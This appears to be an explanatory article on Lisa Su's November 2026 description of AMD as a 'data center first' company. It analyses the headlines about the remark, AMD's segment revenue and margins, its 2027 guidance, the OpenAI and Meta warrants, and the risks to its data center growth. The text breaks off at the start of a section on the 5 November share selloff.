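# AMD as a "data center first" company: Lisa Su's statements of November 2026

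## What Lisa Su said in November 2026

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs processors for servers, personal computers and game consoles. In an interview in early November 2026, its chief executive, Lisa Su, called AMD a "data center first" company. Data centers house the servers that run cloud services and AI models. A couple of days earlier, Su had told financial analysts on a call that AMD was planning for PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027. Headlines combined the two remarks, and many PC gamers took them to mean that AMD was abandoning its old customers.

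### AMD and its products

AMD designs its chips but does not make them. It used to run its own chip factories, or fabs, and its founder, Jerry Sanders, liked to say that "real men have fabs". By the time of Axios' *CEO Lisa Su on building the new AMD* (2018), AMD had left the manufacturing to partners such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing (TSMC). Su thought that making its own chips had held the company back. So when she talks about expanding AMD's supply, as in the November interview, much of that means getting more output from other companies.

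AMD reports its results in three segments. The Data Center segment covers server processors and AI accelerators, which do most of the arithmetic in AI models. The Client and Gaming segment covers PC processors ("client") along with console chips and graphics products ("gaming"). The Embedded segment covers chips that go inside other equipment, such as cars and network gear. Constellation Research's *AMD continues to ride EPYC, GPU data center waves* lists first-quarter 2026 revenue of $5.8 billion for Data Center, $3.6 billion for Client and Gaming, and $873 million for Embedded.

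AMD sells its server processors under the name EPYC. The fifth generation is Turin and the sixth is Venice, which AMD launched in July 2026. According to *AMD redraws server chip strategy as AI workloads evolve* (Chen, 2026), Su said at the time that AMD was reshaping its plans because AI work was spreading from training models to agents that companies run in their own business. This shift gives ordinary server processors such as EPYC a share in the AI boom alongside accelerators.

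The accelerators are called Instinct. AMD also sells them in Helios, a complete server rack that uses the Instinct MI455X (AMD, 2025). Helios was in production by 23 July 2026, when AMD (2026) announced that leading AI companies would deploy it "at gigawatt scale", referring to the electricity such installations draw. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the companies that described their work with AMD at the same event. A successor platform, with MI500 accelerators and server processors code-named Verano, is due in 2027, according to GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year* (2026).

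PC buyers know AMD for its Ryzen processors, used in desktops and laptops, and its Radeon graphics processors, used mainly in gaming PCs. AMD also designs semi-custom chips for individual customers' products, chiefly game consoles, and counts their sales as gaming revenue. HotHardware's *AMD Posts Record Revenue As Data Center AI Demand Surges 39%* (2026) reported that gaming revenue fell 35% from the previous quarter to $837 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, a drop AMD attributed mainly to semi-custom sales. Gaming revenue was still 50% higher than a year earlier. Because console chips can cause such changes, gaming revenue is a poor measure of how many Radeon cards AMD sold.

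### From the results to the headlines

On 3 November 2026 AMD published its results for the quarter from 28 June to 26 September. Revenue was a record $13.4 billion, about 63% of it from the Data Center segment, while gaming revenue fell 40% from a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026). The PC forecast comes from the analyst call on these results.

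Su gave the interview afterwards to Brian Sozzi, the executive editor of Yahoo Finance, a financial news service whose audience is largely investors. DoNews' *苏姿丰：AMD 是一家数据中心优先的公司*, a short Chinese news item, dates it to 5 November, local time. The exact date relies on DoNews because other outlets are less specific, but it is consistent with the written accounts of the interview that appeared on 6 November and with TechSpot's *AMD wants gamers to remember Radeon loyalty* (2026), which on 13 November placed it "a week ago".

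Also on 6 November, the interview remark and the PC forecast merged into one story, and the argument went on for a month. On 12 November AMD's gaming account on X posted a picture of a person on a beach apparently holding hands with a Radeon card. On 6 December AMD was still assuring people that it had not forgotten gamers and PC users, according to Benchmark.pl's *AMD mówi, że kocha graczy. Prawdziwe pieniądze zarabia gdzie indziej* (2026; Polish for, roughly, "AMD says it loves gamers. It makes the real money elsewhere").

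### The interview

Judging by the written accounts, most of the conversation was about demand for computing and whether AMD could keep up with it. *AMD si definisce un'azienda 'data center first'* (Tagliaferri, 2026) summarises Su's argument, which began with how technology companies plan. They usually work in yearly cycles and fix budgets and targets in advance. AI upsets this, because a new application can win a very large number of users within weeks and then need servers that nobody had planned for.

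Su's example was Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which had passed 10 million activations within 45 days. Demand for servers depends more on daily use than on activations, but the example shows why a hardware supplier might find last year's forecasts useless.

DoNews reports that companies that used to set their investment budgets once a year now adjust them more often, and that AMD is responding by raising its supply and working with customers to deploy larger systems.

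Tagliaferri reports that Su also said AMD expects data center revenue to rise 50% from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth, and aims to more than double that business in 2027. Data center revenue was $8.5 billion in the third quarter, so a 50% rise would bring it to about $12.7 billion, nearly as much as AMD's total revenue in its record third quarter. Data center revenue for all of 2026 would then be roughly $34 billion, and more than doubling it would bring the 2027 figure to upwards of $67 billion.

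Su had already stated the 2027 aim in August, when she told analysts that AMD expected data center revenue to "more than double year-over-year in 2027", as AInauten's *AMD’s data center business is booming while gaming takes a backseat* noted. Little in the November interview suggested that AMD had changed its plans since then.

In the English wording that TechSpot printed, the sentence that made the headlines began "We are a data center first company, that is our profile". After a "you know", Su gave a reason in the same sentence, that "people need more computing to power all these applications". Most of the coverage left out the reason. With it included, the sentence reads as a remark about why AMD's customers keep ordering more, and "all these applications" refers back to the earlier point about Muse and similar applications.

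It is less clear exactly what Sozzi asked, because TechSpot and Tagliaferri both print Su's answer without the question. Tagliaferri puts the answer directly after the two growth figures, so Sozzi most likely asked about growth and is unlikely to have asked how AMD's product lines rank. This inference assumes that Tagliaferri's summary follows the order of the conversation, which it may not.

Asked whether AMD might raise its forecasts again, Su replied that growth still had ample room to speed up, and that AMD would have to prove it quarter by quarter. She also addressed Wall Street's worries about spending by the hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft and Meta that run very large data centers. Tagliaferri places both exchanges in the Yahoo Finance interview, which also included the "data center first" sentence. This supports the reading that Su was speaking to shareholders throughout,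 since a chief executive who wants to calm investors about data center spending has an obvious reason to stress the importance of data centers to the company and no particular reason to mention graphics cards.

### What the headlines added

The most visible addition to Su's statement was the word "now". TechRadar's *AMD was a lot of people's last hope* has run under two headlines, and in both Su says that AMD is "now" a data center first company, but the article's own summary quotes her without the word. Two days later, Nerces (2026), in *Vous en doutiez ?*, went further and put "désormais" (French for "now") inside a direct quotation of Su. The word does not appear in the English sentence that TechSpot printed, or in Tagliaferri's Italian or DoNews' Chinese version.

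Adding "now" to "we are a data center first company" turns a description into an announcement of a change, and people who buy Radeon cards will ask what changed this week. TechSpot's writer quoted the sentence correctly but also treated it as an announcement, using the verb "announce."

The second addition was the PC forecast. In one of TechRadar's two headlines, Su both declares AMD data center first and predicts that PC sales will "plummet" by a double-digit percentage. "Plummet" is the headline writer's word. On the call, Su was describing AMD's planning assumption for the whole PC market, not a decision about how many PC chips AMD wants to sell. Neither remark supports the idea that AMD's turn to data centers would cause PC sales to fall, though placing the two side by side makes that easy to infer.

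Press coverage also raised the claim that AMD has dropped gamers. TechRadar attributed the word "abandonment" to gamers themselves, which is fair reporting of a reaction. But the contrast between data centers and consumers was TechRadar's own. Su had spoken of AMD's "ability to help our customers", and the article added that these customers were, sadly, data centers and not consumers. TechSpot credited Su with a "what are gamers?" attitude. The phrase is TechSpot's shorthand for an attitude it also sees at Nvidia, AMD's larger rival in graphics chips, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a quote from Su.

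The critics' reading partly follows from Su's words. Putting data centers first means putting other businesses after them, so Nerces had good reason to write that consumers and gaming had moved to second place in AMD's strategy, though that falls short of abandoning them. Hunt (2026), in *AMD’s CEO called it a “data center first company”*, was one of the few to suggest on the first day of the uproar that people might be misconstruing Su. Hunt thought Su was telling investors where the money is, and that gamers would do better to watch where AMD puts its resources next. That seems more useful to argue about, since a phrase in an interview can't settle whether AMD is abandoning gamers.

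### Earlier uses of the phrase

Su's sentence was at least two years old, so "now" is a misleading gloss. In September 2024, at Goldman Sachs' Communacopia technology conference, she said, "So, we really are a datacenter first company."

The coverage in 2024 was also similar. *CEO Lisa Su says AMD is now a data center-first company* (2024), by the technology journalist Anton Shilov, added the same "now" in its headline, although Shilov acknowledged in the first paragraph that AMD could have called itself a data center company for quite some time. *AMD made a statement that devastated gamers!*, from ShiftDelete.Net Global, is undated but cites data center revenue of $2.8 billion for the latest quarter, which is the figure for spring 2024. So gamers had already seen similar coverage, and AMD went on to launch more Radeon cards, including the entry-level RX 9050 in July 2026, which received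 dismal reviews.

The strategy behind the phrase goes back even further, to May 2015, when Su called the data center push "probably the single biggest bet we are making as a company" at the first analyst day after she became chief executive (Fortune, 2015). AMD's data center business brought in less than $300 million a year at the time. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it brought in more than 28 times as much. In 2015, AMD was already hoping that data centers would make up for weak PC sales. The plan also drew on gaming, by combining the kind of graphics chip found in consoles with conventional computer processors.

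Between the two uses of the phrase, Su and AMD made the same point in other words several times. At *UBS's 2025 Global Technology and AI Conference* (2025), on 3 December, the bank's analyst Tim Arcuri credited Su with taking AMD from less than 20% data center to nearly 50%, partly through a decision made years earlier. The keynote a month later, transcribed in Rev's *AMD at CES 2026* (2026), described AI as "absolutely our number one priority at AMD", even though CES is a consumer electronics show and its audience might have minded. In its results release of May 2026, AMD called the Data Center segment the primary driver of its revenue and earnings growth. This claim is more specific than "data center first" and arguably stronger, because it also covers profit.

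In her 2024 remark, unlike the 2026 one, Su gave a reason that anyone could check, a difference the headlines missed. She said she thought data centers had made up "over 50% of our revenue" in the latest quarter. This was slightly too high. Shilov put the share at 48%, which still made data centers AMD's largest business by a wide margin, with $2.834 billion in revenue against $1.492 billion from PC processors and $648 million from gaming.

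The data center share of revenue rose unevenly after that. According to GamesBeat, it was 42% in the second quarter of 2025 and 58% a year later. It reached about 63% in the third quarter of 2026. If "first" means more than half of revenue, the description was slightly premature in 2024, wrong in mid-2025 and correct by the time Su repeated it to Sozzi. If it only means the largest single business, a much smaller share would be enough. Su did not specify a measure in November 2026 and used only the word "profile".

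## How much of AMD's revenue and profit comes from data centers

Judged by revenue and profit, Su's description of AMD as a "data center first" company was accurate in November 2026. In the third quarter, the Data Center segment brought in 64% of AMD's revenue and about 74% of the operating income that AMD assigns to its three segments. Operating income is revenue minus the costs of making, developing and selling products, before interest and taxes. Operating margin is operating income divided by revenue.

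### The third quarter of 2026

| Segment | Revenue | Change on a year earlier | Share of revenue | Operating income | Share of segment operating income | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | $8.546 billion | +97% | 63.9% | $2.882 billion | 73.7% | 34% |
| Client and Gaming | $3.722 billion | −8% | 27.8% | $573 million | 14.7% | 15% |
| Embedded | $1.109 billion | +29% | 8.3% | $453 million | 11.6% | 41% |
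| All three | $13.377 billion | +45% | 100% | $3.908 billion | 100% | 29% |

The revenue and income figures for the two larger segments come from Blackwood (2026), *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*. The Embedded figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), which matches Blackwood on the other two segments. Dividing these figures gives the shares and margins. According to Kovar (2026), *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, Su rounded the data center share to 64% on the analyst call and said it was 47% a year earlier. TechSpot's 63% is the same figure rounded down.

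AMD's operating income in the third quarter was $2.832 billion, about $1.08 billion less than the three segments' combined total, because AMD keeps some costs out of the segment accounts. AMD (2026) explained in its second-quarter release that these costs are mainly the shares it pays to employees and the gradual write-off of intangible assets from companies it has bought. The gap was similar in the first quarter ($1.04 billion) and the second ($1.08 billion).

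Outsiders can't assign these costs to the right segments, but the Data Center segment earned most of AMD's operating income however they are divided. Its share is 64% if all the costs are charged to it and about 77% if they are spread across segments in proportion to revenue.

In AMD's Client and Gaming segment, client revenue rose 7% to $2.949 billion, while gaming revenue fell 40% to $773 million, less than 6% of the company's revenue. AMD attributed the fall mainly to semi-custom chips and graphics. It publishes a single operating income figure for the two businesses, so it's not possible to tell from its accounts whether Radeon cards make money.

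### Why the profit share is larger than the revenue share

Data Center accounted for 63.9% of AMD's revenue and 73.7% of its profit. Its share of profit was higher because its 33.7% margin was about 1.15 times the 29.2% average for all segments.

Embedded is AMD's most profitable segment per dollar of sales, with a margin of 41%. Client and Gaming, with a margin of 15%, pulls the company's average below Data Center's. Without Client and Gaming, Data Center would have 88% of the remaining revenue but only 86% of the remaining operating income.

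A year earlier, in the third quarter of 2025, Data Center's shares of revenue and segment operating income were almost equal, at 47% and 48%. Constellation Research lists operating income for that quarter of $1.07 billion for Data Center, $867 million for Client and Gaming and $283 million for Embedded. Data Center's operating margin was about 25%, and Client and Gaming's was about 21%. The gap between the two shares opened because Data Center's margin rose by nine percentage points over the following year while Client and Gaming's fell by six.

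AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, attributed the company's profit growth to operating leverage, with data centers providing the scale. Designing a processor costs about the same whether AMD sells a hundred thousand or several million of them, so once sales cover that cost, more of each additional dollar is profit. The Data Center segment's results fit this explanation. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, its revenue grew by $1.83 billion and its operating income by $0.78 billion, or 43 cents for each additional dollar of revenue, compared with an average of 31 cents per dollar in the second quarter.

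Leverage also works in reverse, as in Client and Gaming. Over the year, the segment's revenue fell by roughly $0.3 billion and its operating income by almost as much, $294 million. Leverage alone should produce a smaller fall in income, because a company that sells fewer chips also pays to make fewer of them. Higher development spending or a shift towards less profitable products could account for the rest. It is hard to tell which, because client and gaming profits are combined in one figure.

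AMD expects fourth-quarter revenue of $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, which would put it ahead of Intel for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*. 凤凰网 reports that AMD also expects a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, of about 55%, down from 56%, and operating expenses of about $3.75 billion. These adjusted figures exclude share-based pay and acquisition costs, so they are comparable with the segment totals. Gross profit would be $9.35 billion (55% of $17 billion), and subtracting operating expenses would leave operating income of $5.6 billion. That is about 33% of revenue, up from 29% in the third quarter despite the lower gross margin.

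### How the balance shifted

Data Center's current lead over Client and Gaming is recent. The table's figures for the third quarter of 2025 come from Constellation Research, and the rest come from AMD's second-quarter release, Blackwood and 凤凰网.

| Quarter | Data Center revenue | Client and Gaming revenue | Data Center share of revenue | Data Center share of segment operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
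| Q1 2025 | $3.7 billion | $2.9 billion | 49% | 53% |
| Q2 2025 | $3.2 billion | $3.6 billion | 42% | none (a loss) |
| Q3 2025 | $4.3 billion | $4.0 billion | 47% | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $5.8 billion | $3.6 billion | 56% | 64% |
| Q2 2026 | $6.7 billion | $3.8 billion | 58% | 68% |
| Q3 2026 | $8.5 billion | $3.7 billion | 64% | 74% |

Data Center revenue must have been at least $5.0 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, or 48% of the $10.3 billion total that AMD (2026) reported. According to the partial transcript in 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), Su said on the November call that data center growth from one quarter to the next had sped up throughout 2026. Growth was 16% in the second quarter, so it must have been lower in the first, when revenue reached $5.8 billion.

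Data Center had become AMD's largest segment by the spring quarter of 2024, when it brought in more revenue than PC processors and gaming combined. It would therefore have been the largest even if those two had been reported as one segment, as they are now. But in the second quarter of 2025, Client and Gaming had nearly $400 million more revenue than Data Center, which made an operating loss of $155 million. That loss included $800 million in charges from US export controls on the MI308, an Instinct accelerator. Without those charges, Data Center would have earned about $645 million, still less than the $767 million that Client and Gaming earned.

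Almost all of the change since then has come from Data Center's growth. Client and Gaming had slightly more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ($3.72 billion) than in the second quarter of 2025 ($3.62 billion), when it was the largest segment, but it is now less than half the size of Data Center. If its revenue had stayed at the level of the third quarter of 2025 instead of falling 8%, Data Center's share of revenue would still have reached about 62%. The drop therefore explains less than two of the 17 percentage points by which that share rose over the year.

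Client and Gaming's profit was one-fourth lower in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second quarter of 2025, despite slightly higher sales. For PC buyers, this is a better reason for concern than the segment's share of revenue, because a falling margin gives AMD a reason to direct new investment elsewhere.

The same accounts support Su's statement in AMD (2026)'s first-quarter release, from May 2026, that Data Center was "now" the primary driver of AMD's growth. Su did use the word "now", but about growth and six months before the headlines did. In the first quarter of 2026, Data Center supplied about three quarters of AMD's year-over-year revenue growth and 88% of the growth in segment operating income. By the third quarter, it supplied more than all of the revenue growth. Data Center revenue rose by $4.2 billion from a year earlier, while AMD's total rose by $4.1 billion because Embedded's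 gains did not quite make up for the decline in Client and Gaming.

### What the 2027 guidance leaves for everything else

On the November call, AMD also said it expects revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, with data centers accounting for more than 80% of the total. Both figures appear in 东方财富网 and in *AMD强劲财报刺激盘后股价大涨，预计明年营收增超80%* (郑, 2026). 郑, a Chinese business reporter, adds that the growth rate is more than twice what AMD had expected at the end of 2025. Three months before the call, AMD had forecast that server revenue would grow by more than 70% in 2027. It now expects server revenue to double, and data center AI revenue to grow faster than it had previously forecast.

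Data centers could make up more than 80% of AMD's revenue without its other businesses shrinking, if data center revenue grew fast enough.

AMD's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 was $10.25 billion, $11.54 billion and $13.38 billion. The company expects $17 billion in the fourth, which would bring the year's total to about $52.2 billion. If Data Center revenue rises 50% in the fourth quarter, as Su forecast, it would make up $33.9 billion of that total, and everything else would make up about $18.3 billion, or 35%.

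Growth of exactly 80% would take total revenue to $93.9 billion in 2027. If Data Center made up exactly 80% of that, it would bring in $75.1 billion and AMD's other businesses $18.8 billion. The other businesses' share of revenue would fall by 15 percentage points, but their revenue would stay about the same. The $0.5 billion increase is too small to be meaningful, since the 3% margin of error on AMD's fourth-quarter figure alone is about that large.

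AMD's other businesses can still grow while the data center share rises, as long as they grow more slowly than the company as a whole. But both guidance figures are minimums, and the result depends heavily on how far AMD exceeds each one. The next table gives 2027 revenue outside Data Center under different assumptions, with the change from 2026 in brackets.

| Growth in AMD's total revenue | Data Center at 80% of revenue | Data Center at 82% | Data Center at 85% |
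|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $18.8 billion (+3%) | $16.9 billion (−8%) | $14.1 billion (−23%) |
| 90% | $19.8 billion (+8%) | $17.8 billion (−3%) | $14.9 billion (−19%) |
| 100% | $20.9 billion (+14%) | $18.8 billion (+3%) | $15.6 billion (−15%) |

The other businesses' revenue would be higher if total growth exceeded the guided figure, but lower if the data center share did. If total revenue grows by 80%, a data center share of just 80.5% is enough to turn a small gain in their revenue into a small decline. The guidance therefore sets a minimum of about $75 billion for Data Center revenue, but no minimum or maximum for the rest. That minimum is 2.2 times the segment's 2026 revenue and well above the roughly $67 billion that doubling alone would give.

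It is also unclear whether the 80% figure applies to all of 2027 or only to the end of it. The summary above 东方财富网's transcript has data centers passing 80% of revenue at the end of 2027, while the transcript itself and 郑 apply the figure to the full year. The full year is probably correct, because it appears in Su's own remarks in the transcript. If the summary is right, the average for 2027 could be lower. At 77%, for example, the other businesses would have revenue of $21.6 billion, 18% more than in 2026.

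Another reason a flat total should not reassure PC and console customers is that it includes Embedded, which is growing quickly. If Embedded's fourth quarter matches its third, it should bring in about $4.1 billion in 2026, leaving about $14.2 billion for Client and Gaming. If Embedded then grows 29% in 2027, its rate in the latest quarter, and AMD only just meets both of its guidance figures, Client and Gaming revenue would fall 5% to about $13.5 billion.

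Client and Gaming revenue may start to fall as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. If AMD takes in $17 billion that quarter, with $12.8 billion from data centers, its other businesses will bring in $4.2 billion, down from $4.8 billion in the third quarter. If Embedded revenue holds steady, Client and Gaming revenue would fall about 17%, to about $3.1 billion, even though AMD's total revenue would be its highest ever.

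## What drives AMD's data center growth and what could slow it

AMD's Data Center segment sells accelerators and server processors, and AMD expects accelerators to bring in more revenue than server processors for the first time in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *AMD Just Doubled Its Own Long-Term Growth Target for 2027* (Ehsan, 2026). If the segment reaches the forecast $12.8 billion that quarter, accelerators would have to bring in more than $6.4 billion, up from less than $4.3 billion in the third quarter. Server processors are also growing quickly and have a much wider range of buyers.

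### Why AI agents need ordinary processors

An AI agent is a program in which a model works through a task one action at a time. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its software. The model, running on accelerators, chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test. An ordinary processor carries it out, because these actions run as ordinary software. The result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. This loop may repeat hundreds of times.

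AI agents use ordinary processors much more than chatbots that only answer questions do, and a large company may have thousands of agents working at once. According to 东方财富网, Su described agents on the November call as working continuously and in parallel across applications and company systems, which raises demand for both accelerators and server processors. Wheatley (2026) goes further in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, writing that agents run much more efficiently on ordinary processors than on accelerators. That is true of the software an agent operates, but the large model directing the agent still generally needs accelerators.

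Accelerators also need host processors, which feed them data and coordinate their work. OpenAI chose AMD's Turin as the host for its first custom accelerators, according to Kovar. AMD can therefore earn revenue even from a customer that designs its own AI chips.

It is hard to tell how much of the growth comes from agents. AMD's server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses each more than doubled over the year; AMD had forecast growth of more than 80%. Su credited agents with a significant part of the increase and gave two personal agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, as examples. But she also said that AMD had gained revenue share and that cloud companies were running more of their own services on EPYC. AMD is probably not growing just by taking customers from Intel, its main rival in server processors, because Intel also reported strong data center growth, according to Wheatley.

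### Turin, Venice and Helion

Su called Turin the most widely deployed EPYC generation in the public cloud, where customers rent computing power instead of buying servers. The largest cloud companies offer more than 540 rentable configurations that use it. Outside the cloud, dozens of companies in finance, communications, retail and health care bought EPYC servers for the first time in the third quarter.

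Venice, its successor, only began to bring in revenue that quarter, so most of its sales should fall in the period covered by AMD's 2027 forecast. Server makers have committed to more than 240 Venice designs, 20% more than for Turin. They planned to have the first systems ready in the fourth quarter, and cloud companies plan to start renting out Venice in early 2027. Su said early demand was the strongest for any new EPYC generation. The number of designs is a weak guide to sales volume, though, because a server maker can commit to a design without ordering a given number of processors.

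AMD has also designed a rack around Venice called Helion (distinct from Helios). It is a reference design that server makers can build and sell. Its all-processor version holds up to 144 Venice processors, each running about 512 threads, or separate streams of instructions, for a total of nearly 74,000 at once. An agent's software needs few threads for most tasks, so one rack could plausibly serve thousands of agents.

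Another version of Helion combines Venice with Instinct accelerators, so a company can run its agents and the model behind them in the same rack. Every major server maker plans to offer Helion, and Su expected the first systems to ship in the fourth quarter. AMD expects its addressable market for server processors to grow to about $220 billion by 2030.

### Helios and the 3 gigawatts planned for 2027

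Each Helios rack holds 72 accelerators and can perform up to 1.4 billion billion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). AMD will also supply Anthropic with the Venice processors, the networking equipment and the ROCm software that lets programmers use the accelerators, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic to deploy AMD Helios in strategic pact* (2026). Designing whole racks lets AMD earn revenue from much more of each installation than selling accelerators alone would.

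AMD began shipping the MI455X accelerator in volume in the third quarter. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were the lead customers, and Su said they had brought their first Helios racks online quickly. She expected shipments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter as server makers such as HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro began selling Helios systems.

Among AMD's largest customers, OpenAI and Meta have each agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators over several years, and Anthropic has agreed to deploy up to 2. About 3 gigawatts are due in 2027, according to Kovar's account of an analyst's question to Su.

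AMD's guidance can be used to estimate its accelerator revenue per gigawatt. Server processors brought in more than accelerators in each of the first three quarters of 2026, so server revenue for those quarters was at least $10.5 billion. If fourth-quarter server revenue is no lower than the third quarter's, the total for 2026 will be at least $14.8 billion. AMD expects to double that in 2027, to roughly $30 billion or more. The guidance implies at least $75 billion for the whole data center segment in 2027. At that minimum, accelerators would bring in at most $45 billion, or about $15 billion for each of the 3 gigawatts.

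This figure per gigawatt is a rough ceiling. AMD will also sell accelerators outside these large projects, which would lower the figure, and it may beat its guidance, which would raise it. The figure still shows roughly how much money depends on each deployment.

### Paying customers in shares

AMD has given two of its largest customers the right to buy a sizeable part of the company. The first was OpenAI, which received a warrant in October 2025. The warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total.

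According to an AMD filing, OpenAI gains the right to buy the shares in stages. It gains the right to the first portion after AMD delivers the first gigawatt of MI450-series accelerators, and to the full amount only if OpenAI, its affiliates or approved third parties buy 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of them $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones.

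Meta later received a similar warrant for up to 160 million shares, which also vests as Meta's purchases rise from 1 gigawatt to 6, according to Channel Post MEA's *AMD and Meta Expanded Their Partnership*. AMD (2026) announced in July that it would itself invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which plans to start deploying its first gigawatt in the first half of 2027.

| Customer | Planned deployment | Financial tie with AMD |
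|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 gigawatts | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Meta | 6 gigawatts | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares; AMD has also bought $1 billion of Meta shares |
| Anthropic | Up to 2 gigawatts | AMD invests up to $5 billion in Anthropic |

When AMD announced the OpenAI deal, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that AMD had 1.62 billion shares outstanding and a market value of $267 billion, which works out to about $165 per share. OpenAI's 160 million shares would have been worth $26 billion at that price and would be worth $96 billion at $600 per share. If both warrants vested in full, OpenAI and Meta would together own about one-sixth of the enlarged company, diluting existing shareholders.

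Critics call such deals circular because value a supplier gives its customer can return as orders. OpenAI's purchases raise AMD's revenue, which tends to raise AMD's share price. A higher share price helps the warrant vest and makes it worth more, and OpenAI could sell the shares to pay for more chips. A fall in AI spending would reverse the loop, hurting AMD's orders, its share price and its customers' ability to pay at the same time. The loop is shorter with Anthropic because AMD invests cash. Arkolith's *AMD's Anthropic Deal Turns MI450 Into a 2 GW Test* asked whether the suppliers that most need demand for AI infrastructure are financing it themselves.

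AMD said in its October 2025 release that it issued OpenAI the warrant "to further align strategic interests", and it called the partnership a win for both companies. The best defense of the warrant is that OpenAI gets no shares until AMD has delivered a full gigawatt, so the warrant does not pay for the first purchases, and AMD owes nothing if the orders never come.

That is a good answer to the suspicion that the demand is fictitious, but OpenAI may be buying at a steep discount. If the shares vested evenly, OpenAI would receive about 27 million shares per gigawatt. They would be worth $4.4 billion at the price before the deal and $10.8 billion at the closing price on 5 November 2026. AMD's revenue per gigawatt is probably no more than about $15 billion. Even $4.4 billion would be a large rebate, and AMD's shareholders would bear the cost.

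In the third quarter, AMD took a charge of $1.097 billion, or $0.66 per share, because the estimated value of customer warrants had changed. The charge used no cash, and AMD excludes it from its adjusted earnings. Ehsan reports that Jean Hu, the chief financial officer, said the warrants will start to dilute other shareholders once customers meet the conditions for vesting and exercise. Profit per share could therefore grow more slowly than revenue.

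At $15 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's 2 gigawatts would bring AMD $30 billion. That is six times what AMD has committed to invest in Anthropic, so Anthropic would have to find most of the money elsewhere.

### A few buyers with very large orders

OpenAI and Meta account for 12 of the 14 gigawatts in the three agreements. If one customer postponed one gigawatt beyond 2027, AMD could lose up to $15 billion of that year's revenue, about 16% of the $94 billion its guidance implies. *AMD’s Lisa Su Says the Market Is Being “Short-Sighted” About AI* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that AMD bases its guidance on customers' plans, which can shrink if customers find they have built too much.

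AMD has some protection because its server processors sell to banks, retailers and hospitals as well as AI companies, and smaller cloud companies such as Vultr and TensorWave have also chosen Helios. EuroHPC, the European supercomputing body, picked another Instinct accelerator, the MI430X, for a machine due in the second half of 2027. But the hyperscalers are also large buyers of EPYC, so a general cut in their spending would affect both processor and accelerator sales. The smaller customers could help replace a modest delayed order, but probably not a whole gigawatt at short notice.

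Customers that want the racks may have nowhere to put them. When asked on the call whether customers would have the land and financing for 2027, Su said AMD had planned the expansion with them. She said AMD had good visibility into land, power and other infrastructure, and knew which data centers its accelerators were going to.

That answer is fairly strong on land and power, because a named site with a power connection is much harder to invent than a sales target. It is weaker on financing, which the question raised but the reply Kovar quotes does not mention. Financing matters because AI companies that are still losing money depend on investors and lenders to pay for their racks.

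### Competition and inventory

Helios competes with complete racks from Nvidia. AMD says Helios delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar than the leading competing system. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, so this measures how much AI work a customer gets for its money. AMD made the comparison itself, and "up to" means many customers will see a smaller advantage. Large deployments by companies that also buy from Nvidia would be more convincing evidence, but those are only beginning.

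Nvidia has also long had an advantage in software, because developers have written so much of their code for its chips. That advantage may be shrinking. Su gave the example of an Anthropic engineer who used Claude, the company's AI model, to get Anthropic's latest model running well on AMD's MI355X accelerators in a single weekend. If AI can convert code that quickly, Nvidia's software is less of a threat to AMD. But this should also worry AMD a little, because the same tools would make it easier for its customers to switch to their own chips.

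Customers' own chips may be harder for AMD to compete with, since some of its largest buyers design them. According to the summary in 东方财富网, customers weigh deployment cost, flexibility and how quickly they can get a system running. A chip designed for one company's models can be cheaper to run, but it takes years to develop and may not suit the next generation of models well. AMD has hedged by selling host processors for custom accelerators, as it does to OpenAI, but a host processor is a small part of such a system. AMD has also agreed to buy Taalas, which designs specialized chips that run finished models quickly and efficiently.

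AMD's inventory of unsold parts and chips reached $11.463 billion in the third quarter, an increase that Ehsan puts at 35%. AMD built it up mainly to prepare for data center orders, and the amount is reasonable if those orders arrive. AMD's forecast for the fourth quarter implies product costs of about $7.7 billion, so the inventory would last about four and a half months at that rate. It would last just over three months at the average rate implied for 2027.

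Stockpiling accelerators is risky because they lose value quickly. Any MI455X chips left over when the MI500 arrives in 2027 would probably sell at a discount. Stockpiling also uses cash. AMD's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in equipment, fell to $554 million in the third quarter. AMD has invested or promised to invest $6 billion in Meta and Anthropic, almost 11 times that amount.

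AMD also faces a supply shortage for now. "It is true that demand is higher than supply," Su told analysts. In October she visited Taiwan to meet TSMC and other suppliers, and said afterwards that AMD would increase its supply substantially in 2027. Excess demand makes unsold chips less likely, but customers who fear a shortage sometimes order more than they need and cancel once supply improves.

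### The selloff of 5 November and what followed

Investors had become nervous about AMD before Su gave her interview. The shares reached a record of about $658 on 6 October but were down almost a quarter over the month before the results. They closed at $483.90 on 3 November and rose above $520 in after-hours trading once AMD published its results, but lost nearly all of that gain by the next day's close.

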